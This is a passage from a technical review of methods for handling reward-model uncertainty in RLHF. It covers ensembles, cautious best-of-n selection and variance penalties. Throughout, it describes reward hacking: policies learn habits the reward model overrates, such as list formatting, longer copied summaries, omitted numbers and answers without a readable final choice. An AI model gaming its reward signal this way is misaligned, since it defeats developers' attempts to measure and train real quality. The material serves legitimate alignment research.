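The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out data but often chose different outputs. On Reddit summaries, for example, the accuracy of the largest models was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40% if they did not. On the assistant task, the rates of agreement were 55% and 44%.

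Shared pretraining also hides part of the optimizer's curse. On Reddit summarization, one large reward model gave an average score of 2.88 to the summaries it ranked best of 64. Other models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore detect less than half of the overestimate that differently pretrained models reveal.

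The first test of the finished policies used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the small ones. When a single 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the larger model scored the selected summary above an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. On the assistant task, with 32 samples, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

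Reinforcement learning gave the same order in most settings, but the benefit of an ensemble depended on how far the KL penalty let the policy move. On the assistant task with the largest reward models, the single reward model and the pretraining ensemble both reached an average reward of 0.76 at a KL coefficient of 0.3. At 0.01, the ensemble reached 2.65 and the single model 2.25. With the smallest reward models, even the pretraining ensemble did not prevent overoptimisation. On Reddit summaries, lowering the coefficient from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced its result from −0.34 to −0.82.

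The second evaluation used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on the preference data, to compare the answers in both orders. Single reward models again did worse than ensembles in best-of-n on both tasks. Ensembles with varied pretraining had a statistically significant advantage over those with varied fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, but not on the assistant task.

Pretraining five models is too expensive for most developers. They could try to get similar variety by building reward models on different public base models, though those base models probably share much of their training text.

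### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up in training. After training against the pretraining ensemble, their assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries became twice as long and included longer passages copied from the post. News summaries, which training rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers, leaving fewer claims that could be wrong.

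The ensemble gave no protection, because its members all scored these changes as improvements. A policy can move so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The researchers used the average score in this check, but a penalty on disagreement would have little effect when the members agree.

A short calculation shows how shared errors weaken both averaging and penalising. Suppose that each of K reward models makes an error with variance e² on an answer, and that the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Then:

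error variance of the average score = e² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

expected variance between the scores = e² · (1 − ρ)

With five models and a correlation of 0.2, the average score has an error variance of 0.36e², and the variance between the scores is 0.8e². If the correlation rises to 0.8, the average score's error variance more than doubles to 0.84e², but the variance between the scores falls to 0.2e², so the ensemble appears more certain even though it is less accurate. Adding models hardly helps at this correlation, since even an infinite number would leave an error variance of 0.8e².

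### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n and, with a small KL penalty, prevent it in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Both found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they disagree about the errors that remain.

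The choice of seeds cannot explain why Coste and colleagues got the more optimistic result. They varied only the fine-tuning seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this produces the weaker kind of ensemble.

The labels are a better explanation. In the first study, the gold reward model both labelled the training pairs and scored the finished policy. If it overrated long answers, a policy that wrote longer answers would score better, and the evaluation would miss the error. The added label noise also had no consistent direction, unlike human annotators' preference for confident prose. Human labels can give every reward model trained on them the same bias.

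The choice of evaluator matters even when the preference labels come from humans. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's ratings showed further optimisation making answers worse in more cases than the larger reward model's scores did. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it could share their mistakes. The researchers discovered the tendency to write lists only by reading the outputs and counting.

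Sample answers from Coste and colleagues show a similar limit. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a more orderly answer but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 70 miles east of the city. The airport is a short drive south. A small policy will make factual mistakes whatever reward it is trained on, and a gold reward model may not detect them.

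### Averaging compared with penalising

Both studies report results for the plain average and the average minus a penalty. The table gives win rates and rewards for ensembles of five. The rows for Coste and colleagues use noisy labels and show how often the gold reward was higher than with a single reward model, so 50% means no improvement. The rows for Eisenstein and colleagues use 3-billion-parameter reward models with different pretraining and the larger reward model as the judge. Their reinforcement learning rows use a KL coefficient of 0.01.

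| Study and setting | Stage | Single model | Average | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, 7-million-parameter reward models | Best-of-n | 50% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Coste and colleagues, 1.3-billion-parameter reward models | Best-of-n | 50% | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Best-of-n | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, assistant | Best-of-n | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
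| Coste and colleagues, 7-million-parameter reward models | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Coste and colleagues, 1.3-billion-parameter reward models | Reinforcement learning | 50% | 56.2% | 63.1% |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Reinforcement learning | 1.73 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, assistant | Reinforcement learning | 2.25 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain in every row. Subtracting one standard deviation changed the best-of-n win rate by between −1.9 and +1.0 points across all the model sizes and ensemble types that Eisenstein and colleagues tested on these two tasks.

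The results for reinforcement learning conflict. In the first study, averaging alone barely helped the smallest reward models, and the penalty accounted for more than half of the gain at both sizes. In the second study, the penalty added almost nothing in the rows shown and made results worse elsewhere. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, at a KL coefficient of 0.025, it reduced the pretraining ensemble's result from 1.22 to 0.64.

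Noisy labels may be part of the reason, since they make the members disagree more and leave more for a penalty to correct. Eisenstein and colleagues also saw a slight advantage for cautious rules with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, which fits this explanation. A penalty also narrows the differences between rewards, so the policy may move less at the same KL coefficient. Some of the benefit could come from this weaker optimisation rather than from identifying doubtful answers.

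*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a third study that supports averaging. The researchers built ensembles of three on a 7-billion-parameter model, using separate reward models, small heads or low-rank adapters. They ran best-of-n with 50, 100 and 200 samples. They ran reinforcement learning with only the heads and the adapters, because three separate models did not fit in memory. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of an older model.

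Every ensemble had a higher win rate than a single reward model, and all the main results used the average. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from that average made no significant difference at any multiplier tested. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, and the one trained with heads scored 4.20. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.1, so it is unclear which policy is better.

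### Reward models that report their own variance

A single reward model that outputs a variance allows a cleaner test of the uncertainty penalty than an ensemble, which mixes the effect of the penalty with the effect of averaging. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained such a model with 8 billion parameters in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, using ratings of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. The model outputs a mean and a variance for each quality, and the sum of the variances is its uncertainty. They also measured disagreement among an ensemble of three versions of the model.

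The study covers more uses than the others. In best-of-n, answers improved as the number of samples grew, but the reward models selected answers by score alone, so this test provides little evidence about the value of the uncertainty. In the second use, a policy repeatedly wrote answers to 8,000 prompts, the reward model was used to form pairs from them, and the policy was trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation. The policy got worse when trained on all the pairs, but when trained on only the half with the lowest uncertainty, it outperformed a policy trained with a reward model chosen to suit that policy. Lou and colleagues do not report a run that dropped half of the pairs at random, which would show whether the uncertainty or the smaller dataset made the difference.

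In reinforcement learning, the method penalised any answer whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the original 60.2% of the time without the penalty, and more often with it. This gain comes from the penalty, because the method did no averaging. The highest of the three thresholds worked best, and lower ones left the policy with fewer useful answers to learn from.

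It is less clear what the variance measures. Its training target is the spread of human ratings, but Lou and colleagues use it to detect unfamiliar answers. They list three multiplications of large numbers as examples of unfamiliar material, and the reward models were much less certain about these. All three answers are correct, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them would penalise correct answers for being unusual.

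*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in reward models that learn a mean and standard deviation for each answer from preferences alone. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the size of the uncertainty. In practice, the predicted standard deviation also rose and fell with the mean, so it added little information. The paper's remedy is to label each answer as poor, middling or good, using two quality thresholds. If an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding a lower threshold of −1 and a 50% chance of exceeding an upper threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

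The labels came from an existing reward model or from a DeepSeek judge. The corrected reward model beat the alternatives in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, as measured by a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. Some of this improvement must come from the extra labels, which the alternatives did not receive. A comparison within best-of-n is more informative about uncertainty. Selecting by a low quantile of the reward distribution gave a higher gold reward than selecting by a higher quantile. This favours penalising uncertainty, but Fang and colleagues report the comparison only for best-of-n selection.

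Three simpler reward models in the same study performed about equally well in best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, the one trained on majority votes and the one that predicted a variance without the extra labels both deteriorated quickly. The third was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Best-of-n performance was therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning.

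A Bayesian treatment can also help without any penalty. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward as a weighted sum of a few non-negative features, with probability distributions over both the features and their weights. This is meant to stop the reward model relying on misleading cues such as length. In best-of-n sampling, selecting with an ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation, while the Bayesian model stayed in line with the gold reward.

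Duan and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 75.0% for one policy and from 55.7% to 62.3% for another. But the individual scores they list for the original policies average 67.5% and 62.1%, so the gains are only about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first gain. GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained policy in 50% of comparisons with the original and preferred the original in 22%. For two human experts who compared 50 pairs of answers, the figures were 51% and 31%. These comparisons show that training improved the answers, but not that it improved them more than training with an ordinary reward model would have.

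### No test of a complete pipeline

None of these studies carried one posterior through selection, training, distillation and evaluation. Lou and colleagues came closest by using the same reward model in three ways, but they did so in separate experiments, and no stage used the output of an earlier one. No study passed the uncertainty to a student model through distillation. The final evaluations used reward scores, judges' preferences or benchmark accuracy, and did not include the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes a similar gap in the wider literature, where most studies test a single method of estimating uncertainty on a particular application.

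Results from separate stages cannot be added together. If the selection step removes the answers on which an ensemble disagrees, the ensemble can contribute less in the next step, and the remaining errors are more likely to be shared by its members. A direct test would run the whole pipeline once with the uncertainty estimate available at all four stages, four more times with it removed from a different stage each time, and once without it at any stage. That makes six complete runs before any repeats, and a judge that had no part in training the reward model would need to evaluate the finished models.

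## Cautious selection among sampled answers

An uncertainty estimate takes the least work to use in best-of-n sampling, where it only changes which finished answer the system keeps. In the ensemble experiments above, averaging several scores produced most of the gain at this stage, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement added little. A developer can also be cautious by leaving every score unchanged and limiting how strongly selection favours high scores. This doesn't require estimating how wrong any particular score is, and most of the theory concerns such limits.

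### Why best-of-n gets worse at large n

Suppose scores and true quality both run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores every answer correctly except for one in 10,000, which is worthless but gets the highest score. With n = 100, a worthless answer is selected about 1% of the time. With n = 10,000 this happens 63% of the time, and with n = 50,000 more than 99%. Yet the reward model would look excellent in an ordinary test, with a root-mean-square error of about 0.01.

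Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* In their analysis, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's own answers. They also assume coverage, meaning that the language model already writes good answers reasonably often. The coverage number C compares the language model with an ideal policy. It is the ratio of the ideal policy's probability of writing an answer to the language model's, averaged over the ideal policy's answers. If 5% of the language model's answers are correct and the ideal policy picks one of those at random, C is 20.

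The regret is the gap in average true reward between the ideal policy and the selected answers. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most:

C/n + √n · ε

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one, which increases the second. Huang and colleagues prove that regret actually grows like the second term in some cases. Even with the best choice of n, worst-case regret falls only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's error to one eighth reduces this regret to one quarter. They also prove that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below ¼ · √C · ε, and they give a rule that reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

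Their rule, inference-time pessimism, gives each sampled answer a weight:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

The developer chooses β, and the system sets the threshold λ so that the weights average 1. The system then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. If five answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.47. The top answer then has a 53% chance of being selected, the next two have 33% and 13%, and the other two are never selected. With β = 0.04 the top answer is always selected, and with β = 1 its chance is only 28%.

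No weight can be much larger than 1/β, so no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the original model. With β = 0.1, the worthless answer in the first example is chosen at most about 0.1% of the time, however large n is. A KL penalty with the same β gives much weaker protection, because it still allows an answer's odds relative to another answer to grow by a factor of about 22,000.

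Reward uncertainty enters this rule only through β, whose best value is about ε/√C. The developer therefore needs an average error for the prompt but no information about individual answers. The drawback is that the rule holds back an excellent answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts as much as an equally rare worthless one.

Huang and colleagues compared the pessimistic rule with best-of-n at n = 8,192, using four reward models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the MATH benchmark and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model, the pessimistic rule had higher accuracy in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the margins of error overlapped in all but one. The exception used the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to unselected answers and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%.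 Huang and colleagues also gave the pessimistic rule an advantage by using the best β while keeping n at 8,192, where best-of-n is most exposed to errors.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences were small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong. In the example where 5% of answers are correct, the ideal policy makes each correct answer 20 times as likely, so the largest ratio equals the average ratio. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when these ratios are equal. They expect cautious selection to have a larger advantage where quality varies by degrees, as with the soundness of a proof.

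### Judging selection by win rate

Adam Block, a co-author of that analysis, has since argued that best-of-n is better than the analysis suggests. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the selected answer. They therefore measure a reward model by p, the chance that it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order, and the selected answers by their win rate against the original model's answers.

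By these measures, the regret of best-of-n is at most about n · p, plus the part of the ideal policy that n samples cannot reproduce. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection rule can improve this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. The earlier result relied on rare answers that have a large effect on average reward but hardly affect a win rate.

The right measure depends on what the developer cares about. If 1% of the selected answers are dangerous, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however much harm they do. Win rate is a sensible measure when comparisons are the only evidence of quality, but it can't justify best-of-n to a developer worried about rare, very bad answers.

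Large samples are still a problem under either measure. At n = 50,000, the worthless answer from the first example would be selected almost every time and would then lose almost every comparison. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block draw n answers and pick one at random from the top n/M, such as the top 100 of 1,000 when M is 10. No answer can then become more than about M times as likely as before, so M = 10 gives roughly the same protection as β = 0.1 in the pessimistic rule. They also prove that the pessimistic rule's win-rate regret can be any number of times larger than this rule's. But the developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant unless people need to raise n safely.

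### Setting caution by the spread of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution differs between prompts. They scale scores from 0 to 1 and describe the top of the distribution with a number κ, where the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, which they call light-tailed, one answer in 10,000 scores above 0.99. With κ = 2, which they call heavy-tailed, one in ten does.

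Hsu and colleagues recommend weights that grow exponentially with the score when high scores are rare, because a selection rule must then favour them strongly to gain much. When high scores are common, they recommend weights that grow linearly, since favouring high scores strongly adds little and makes the system more vulnerable to scoring errors. Their method estimates κ for each prompt from the highest √n scores, then chooses a weighting between linear and exponential.

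Hsu and colleagues tested the adaptive method with up to 1,024 answers per prompt, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers and on chat prompts, where a separate reward model judged the answers. True reward eventually fell under best-of-n and exponential weighting, while linear weighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher true reward than linear weighting and avoided the later fall. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be wrong when the distribution of scores has several peaks.

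The linear rule in this comparison may be more cautious than the original rule of Huang and colleagues. The formula Hsu and colleagues give for the weights has no threshold that rises as β falls. In the example with five answers, the top answer's chance of selection could then never exceed 33%, while the original rule can raise it to 100%. If the experiments used the formula as written, this would explain some of the early levelling off.

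The spread of the scores also gives no direct evidence of their errors. A lone high score may belong to an excellent answer or to one the reward model badly overrated, and κ is the same in both cases. The theory behind the method takes the reward model's average error as given and covers only how much a rule can gain by favouring high scores. A developer needs some other measure of quality to learn whether the highest scores are trustworthy.

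### Choosing n with trusted scores

A more expensive judge can provide that measure for a limited set of answers. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use such trusted scores to choose n. They prove that, as n grows, the average true reward of best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction only once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best n.

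Their algorithm, HedgeTune, first converts each reward-model score into a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n · u^(n−1). If q(u) is the average trusted score at that percentile, the result of best-of-n is:

average quality = ∫ q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

HedgeTune finds the n at which the derivative of this expression is zero. If q(u) = u − 0.5u²⁰, quality rises with the score up to about the 89th percentile, then falls to 0.5 at the highest scores. The average quality is 0.48 with one sample, peaks at 0.75 with eight, and drops to 0.57 with a hundred.

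Besides setting n, the developer could use the same trusted scores to choose which answer to keep. In this example, answers near the 89th percentile have an average quality of 0.84, so drawing a hundred answers and keeping the one closest to that percentile would do better than best-of-8. Like the shrinkage correction, this method replaces each score with the average quality of answers at that score, so a larger sample no longer lowers quality. It would require enough trusted scores near the top of the range, where errors matter most, and a similar relation between score and quality across prompts.

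Khalaf and colleagues also apply HedgeTune to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n answers at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. In an artificial test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they made the reward model's ranking wrong only within its top 5%. Soft best-of-n with the best setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onwards. In a second test, they trained 44-million-parameter reward models on labels from a gold reward model. Where gold reward peaked and then fell, tuning avoided the fall. Where the reward model's scores consistently conflicted with the gold model's, the best setting was to ignore them.

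An estimate of the best n can be wrong, especially when it is based on few answers. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by using stored answers to estimate how much each n improves on the original model, then choosing the n with the highest lower confidence bound on that improvement. This gives a statistical guarantee against making the original model worse, and the method chose effective values of n in tests on synthetic data and GSM8K. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) instead weighs a higher reward against the latency of generating more answers, and treats the reward score as the quantity to maximise.

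### Lowering the scores of doubtful answers

The rules above treat two answers with the same score alike, even if only one resembles the reward model's training data. Penalizing each answer for the uncertainty in its score can separate them if the uncertainty estimate is good enough.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested such a penalty in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They extended the Laplace approximation from a linear head to the low-rank adapters of a 70-million-parameter reward model. For small changes in the adapter weights, the score changes almost linearly, which gives:

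variance of the score = g′Σg

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the adapter weights, and g is the gradient, which measures how much the answer's score changes with a small change in each weight. For a linear head, g is the embedding. Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the score.

A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model evaluated the selected answers. Without a penalty, the gold reward eventually fell as n grew. Both penalties helped considerably, and the variance penalty may have done slightly better at smaller n. One possible reason is that score variance often includes a part common to all answers to a prompt. This part cancels when variance penalties are compared between answers, but not when standard-deviation penalties are. In the earlier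 example, offsets shrank the difference between two standard-deviation penalties from 0.8 to about 0.2, but the difference between variance penalties would stay at 0.96.

Averaging the scores of several reward models also worked better than using a single model's score, and adding the Laplace penalty to that average improved the result further. The combined penalty uses only each model's own variance and assumes that the models' errors are independent, so it doesn't measure disagreement between them. Five models with a variance of 1 each have a combined variance of 0.2, whether or not their scores agree. The evidence is limited in the same way as that of Coste and colleagues, because the gold reward model had also labelled the training pairs.

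Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a simpler measure in *From Curiosity to Caution* and check the results against known answers. They train a small network to predict the features that a layer inside the reward model computes for an answer. They train it on the language model's own unlabeled answers to GSM8K training problems. The network should predict badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to encourage programs to explore unfamiliar situations.

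The language model had 3 billion parameters, and n went up to 512. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best n, then at n = 512. MATH-500 is a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The small network was not trained on either.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
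| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

Adding the penalty to the reward score raised accuracy at n = 512 on all three benchmarks, but selecting by the penalty alone raised it more on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard.

### Typical answers and reliable scores

This result is surprising if the penalty measures how wrong the reward score may be. A bad answer can receive a low score with little uncertainty, so selecting only by low uncertainty should work poorly unless correct answers also tend to have lower uncertainty.

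The small network was trained on the language model's ordinary answers, so its error is low for typical answers, and a typical answer from a reasonably able model is probably more likely to be correct than a strange one. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that on harder problems the reward model relies on misleading cues, while the penalty favours familiar patterns. Part of the gain may therefore come from favouring typical answers rather than from detecting the reward model's errors.

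Their examples suggest that format is one of these patterns. On a laundry problem, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 contained a mistake and lacked the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On a pet shop problem, the penalty moved a correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first. Format may also explain the 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its questions are multiple-choice, so guessing would score far higher. The reward model may have given its top scores to answers with no readable final choice.

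Yu and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a small network that predicted the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's. Selecting by the resulting penalty alone gave 72.9% at n = 512, compared with 79.8% for the original penalty in the same set of runs. The reward model's features clearly help, but they represent an answer's content and layout, so they would also help to recognise a typical answer.

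A closer fit to the features did not make the penalty more useful. Full-size prediction networks had about half the error of the small ones, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80% with the full-size networks and 81% to 82% with the small ones. Yu and colleagues explain that a network that predicts too well also predicts the features of unusual answers, so it no longer singles them out.

Majority voting would be a useful control because it also favours typical answers, by picking the most common final answer in the sample, but uses no reward model. A more direct test would check whether, among answers with the same reward score, the reward model had overrated those with a larger penalty.

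### Choosing the answer most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding favours typical answers by design. It samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. If each sampled answer is equally likely to be right, and similarity measures how useful one answer is when another is right, this choice has the highest expected usefulness. The uncertainty here is about which answer is right, and the basic method uses no reward model.

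Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) study how to combine it with one in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. The combined rule keeps the answer with the highest value of:

score − β · (average distance to the other answers)

They prove that a randomised version of this rule maximises worst-case reward when an adversary can lower one answer's score relative to another's by at most β times the distance between the two answers. The guarantee thus assumes that the reward model makes similar errors on similar answers. Yu and colleagues object that the computation grows with the square of n. With cosine similarity, though, the system can compare each answer's embedding with the average embedding, which takes only n comparisons.

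Ichihara and colleagues sampled 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and selected among them with five reward models on three datasets. A separate reward model judged the selected answers against those from ordinary best-of-n. Selecting by similarity alone lost to best-of-n in 13 of the 15 pairings of reward model and dataset. Its two wins came on prompts about harmlessness, with the two reward models that agreed least with the judge. In one of these cases, the rank correlation between the reward model and the judge was 0.09, and best-of-n lost 52.7% of comparisons to random selection, 57.4% to similarity alone and 62.2% to the combined rule. The combined rule won 57.1% in the other case and between 49.0% and 52.5% in the remaining 13. As on BIG-Bench Hard, favouring typical answers helped most when the reward model was nearly useless.

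A worst-case guarantee did not ensure good results. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomised rule with a KL penalty, which has a similar guarantee for a different set of possible errors. On AlpacaFarm's chat prompts, it won only 5% to 28% of comparisons with best-of-n, and it did worse than random selection with three of the five reward models. They suggest that the reward models' errors may have been larger than the guarantee covers.

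A much simpler rule, which subtracts β divided by the answer's length and so favours longer answers, won between 49.9% and 54.8% of comparisons. It did about as well as the similarity rule, except in the two cases with very poor reward models. Since the judge was also a reward model, some of this gain may come from its bias toward long answers rather than better quality.

### Uncertainty while an answer is being written

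All of these methods choose among complete answers. Reward-guided decoding instead combines the language model's probabilities with a reward score at every token or reasoning step while the answer is being generated. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, notes that this is slow at the token level because the reward model has to score each candidate token. An ensemble of reward models would multiply that computation.

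*Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses uncertainty at the level of reasoning steps. Its value model estimates how promising an unfinished solution is. One part of the network predicts the average value, and another part, trained like an ensemble, produces random variations around it. Repeated draws give a range of plausible values for each partial solution, which the search can use when choosing which solutions to continue.

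*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) accounts for uncertainty about the language model's weights by averaging the next-token probabilities of several versions of the model. It then applies minimum Bayes risk decoding to answers generated from those averages. All the versions must run at once, and they may not fit on one processor.

Neither method penalises uncertainty in a preference reward model at each token. Such a penalty would be harder to design than one for complete answers, because the final reward of an unfinished answer also depends on how it ends. Suppose a half-written proof leads to a correct result half of the time. Its final reward varies widely, yet an estimated value of 0.5 may be exactly right. Penalising that variation would steer the model away from any opening whose outcome is still undecided, so the penalty would have to measure only uncertainty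 about the average reward.

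## Uncertainty in the reinforcement learning update

Reinforcement learning applies reward scores repeatedly to a policy that changes in response to them, whereas best-of-n applies them only once. If the reward model overrates an answer, training makes the policy produce more answers like it, and these get the same inflated scores in the next batch. Training can use an uncertainty estimate in four ways: subtract it from the score, use the lowest reward in a set of plausible ones, penalize changes to the probability of answers with uncertain scores more heavily, or give the advantages of those answers less weight.

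Most of the experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which predates GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict an answer's reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of that prediction.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The ensemble studies described earlier mostly replace the reward r(x, y) with:

r(x, y) − λ · u(x, y)

Here u is the uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. This method is the easiest to add because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. In GRPO, however, standardising the scores undoes part of the penalty. Subtracting the group mean cancels any penalty shared by the whole group, and if the penalty narrows the gaps between scores, dividing by the standard deviation widens them again. The penalty can therefore change which answers training favours, but it can't shrink the update on a prompt where every score is uncertain.

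*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* uses this formula with PPO. The penalty isn't the predicted standard deviation σ but the average overlap between the answer's reward distribution and those of recent answers. For two distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the overlap is:

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The penalty gives the least protection against an overrated answer whose score stands far above the rest, because it shrinks as an answer's overlap with the stored answers falls. Suppose every stored answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while one with a mean of 3 has an overlap of 0.32. At the paper's setting of λ = 10, the penalties are 10 and 3.2, which widens the gap between the two answers from 3 points to nearly 10. An answer with a mean of −3 also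 gets a penalty of only 3.2, so it ends up ahead of the typical answer. Real means vary, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

The method nevertheless did well in its main test. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy 3 billion, and GPT-4o-mini judged the policy's answers against GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate peaked at 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model. Ensembles of five reward models reached 47.0% with the average score, 47.8% with a variance penalty and 50.3% with the lowest score. Penalising σ directly did worse than penalising the overlap. Setting λ to 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. The win rate peaked at step 960 with the new method and at step 640 with the ordinary reward model. A later peak doesn't by itself show better resistance to reward hacking, because a policy that changes more slowly also peaks later.

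*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used the lowest score from three linear heads on one shared network as the reward. The reward model and the policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell over 15 passes of PPO, averaged over three seeds. The three heads reduced this fall about as well as three separate reward models, with less memory and one pass of reward-model training instead of three. No PPO run used the average of the heads, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of caution from the benefit of averaging.

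Singha reports up to 93.6% less reward hacking in a grid world, a toy environment where an agent moves between squares. This result is weak evidence about language models because the setting is so simple.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Subtracting a penalty from each answer's score allows for every score being too high at once, which is often impossible. If a reward model is a linear head on an embedding, an error in the head that overrates one answer may underrate another by the same amount.

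Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use this fact. They consider all heads θ within a certain distance of the trained head θ̂, and train the policy against whichever of them gives it the lowest average reward:

maximise over π, minimise over θ: E_π[θ′z] − E_ref[θ′z] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

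subject to (θ − θ̂)′M(θ − θ̂) ≤ b²

As before, z is an answer's embedding. The matrix M adds up the embeddings in the preference data, so the head can vary most in directions that the data rarely covered. E_ref is the average over a set of reference answers, such as the preferred answer to each prompt in the dataset. Worst-case rules need this average as a reference point.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. If g is the average embedding of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers, the worst-case reward is:

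θ̂′g − b · √(g′M⁻¹g)

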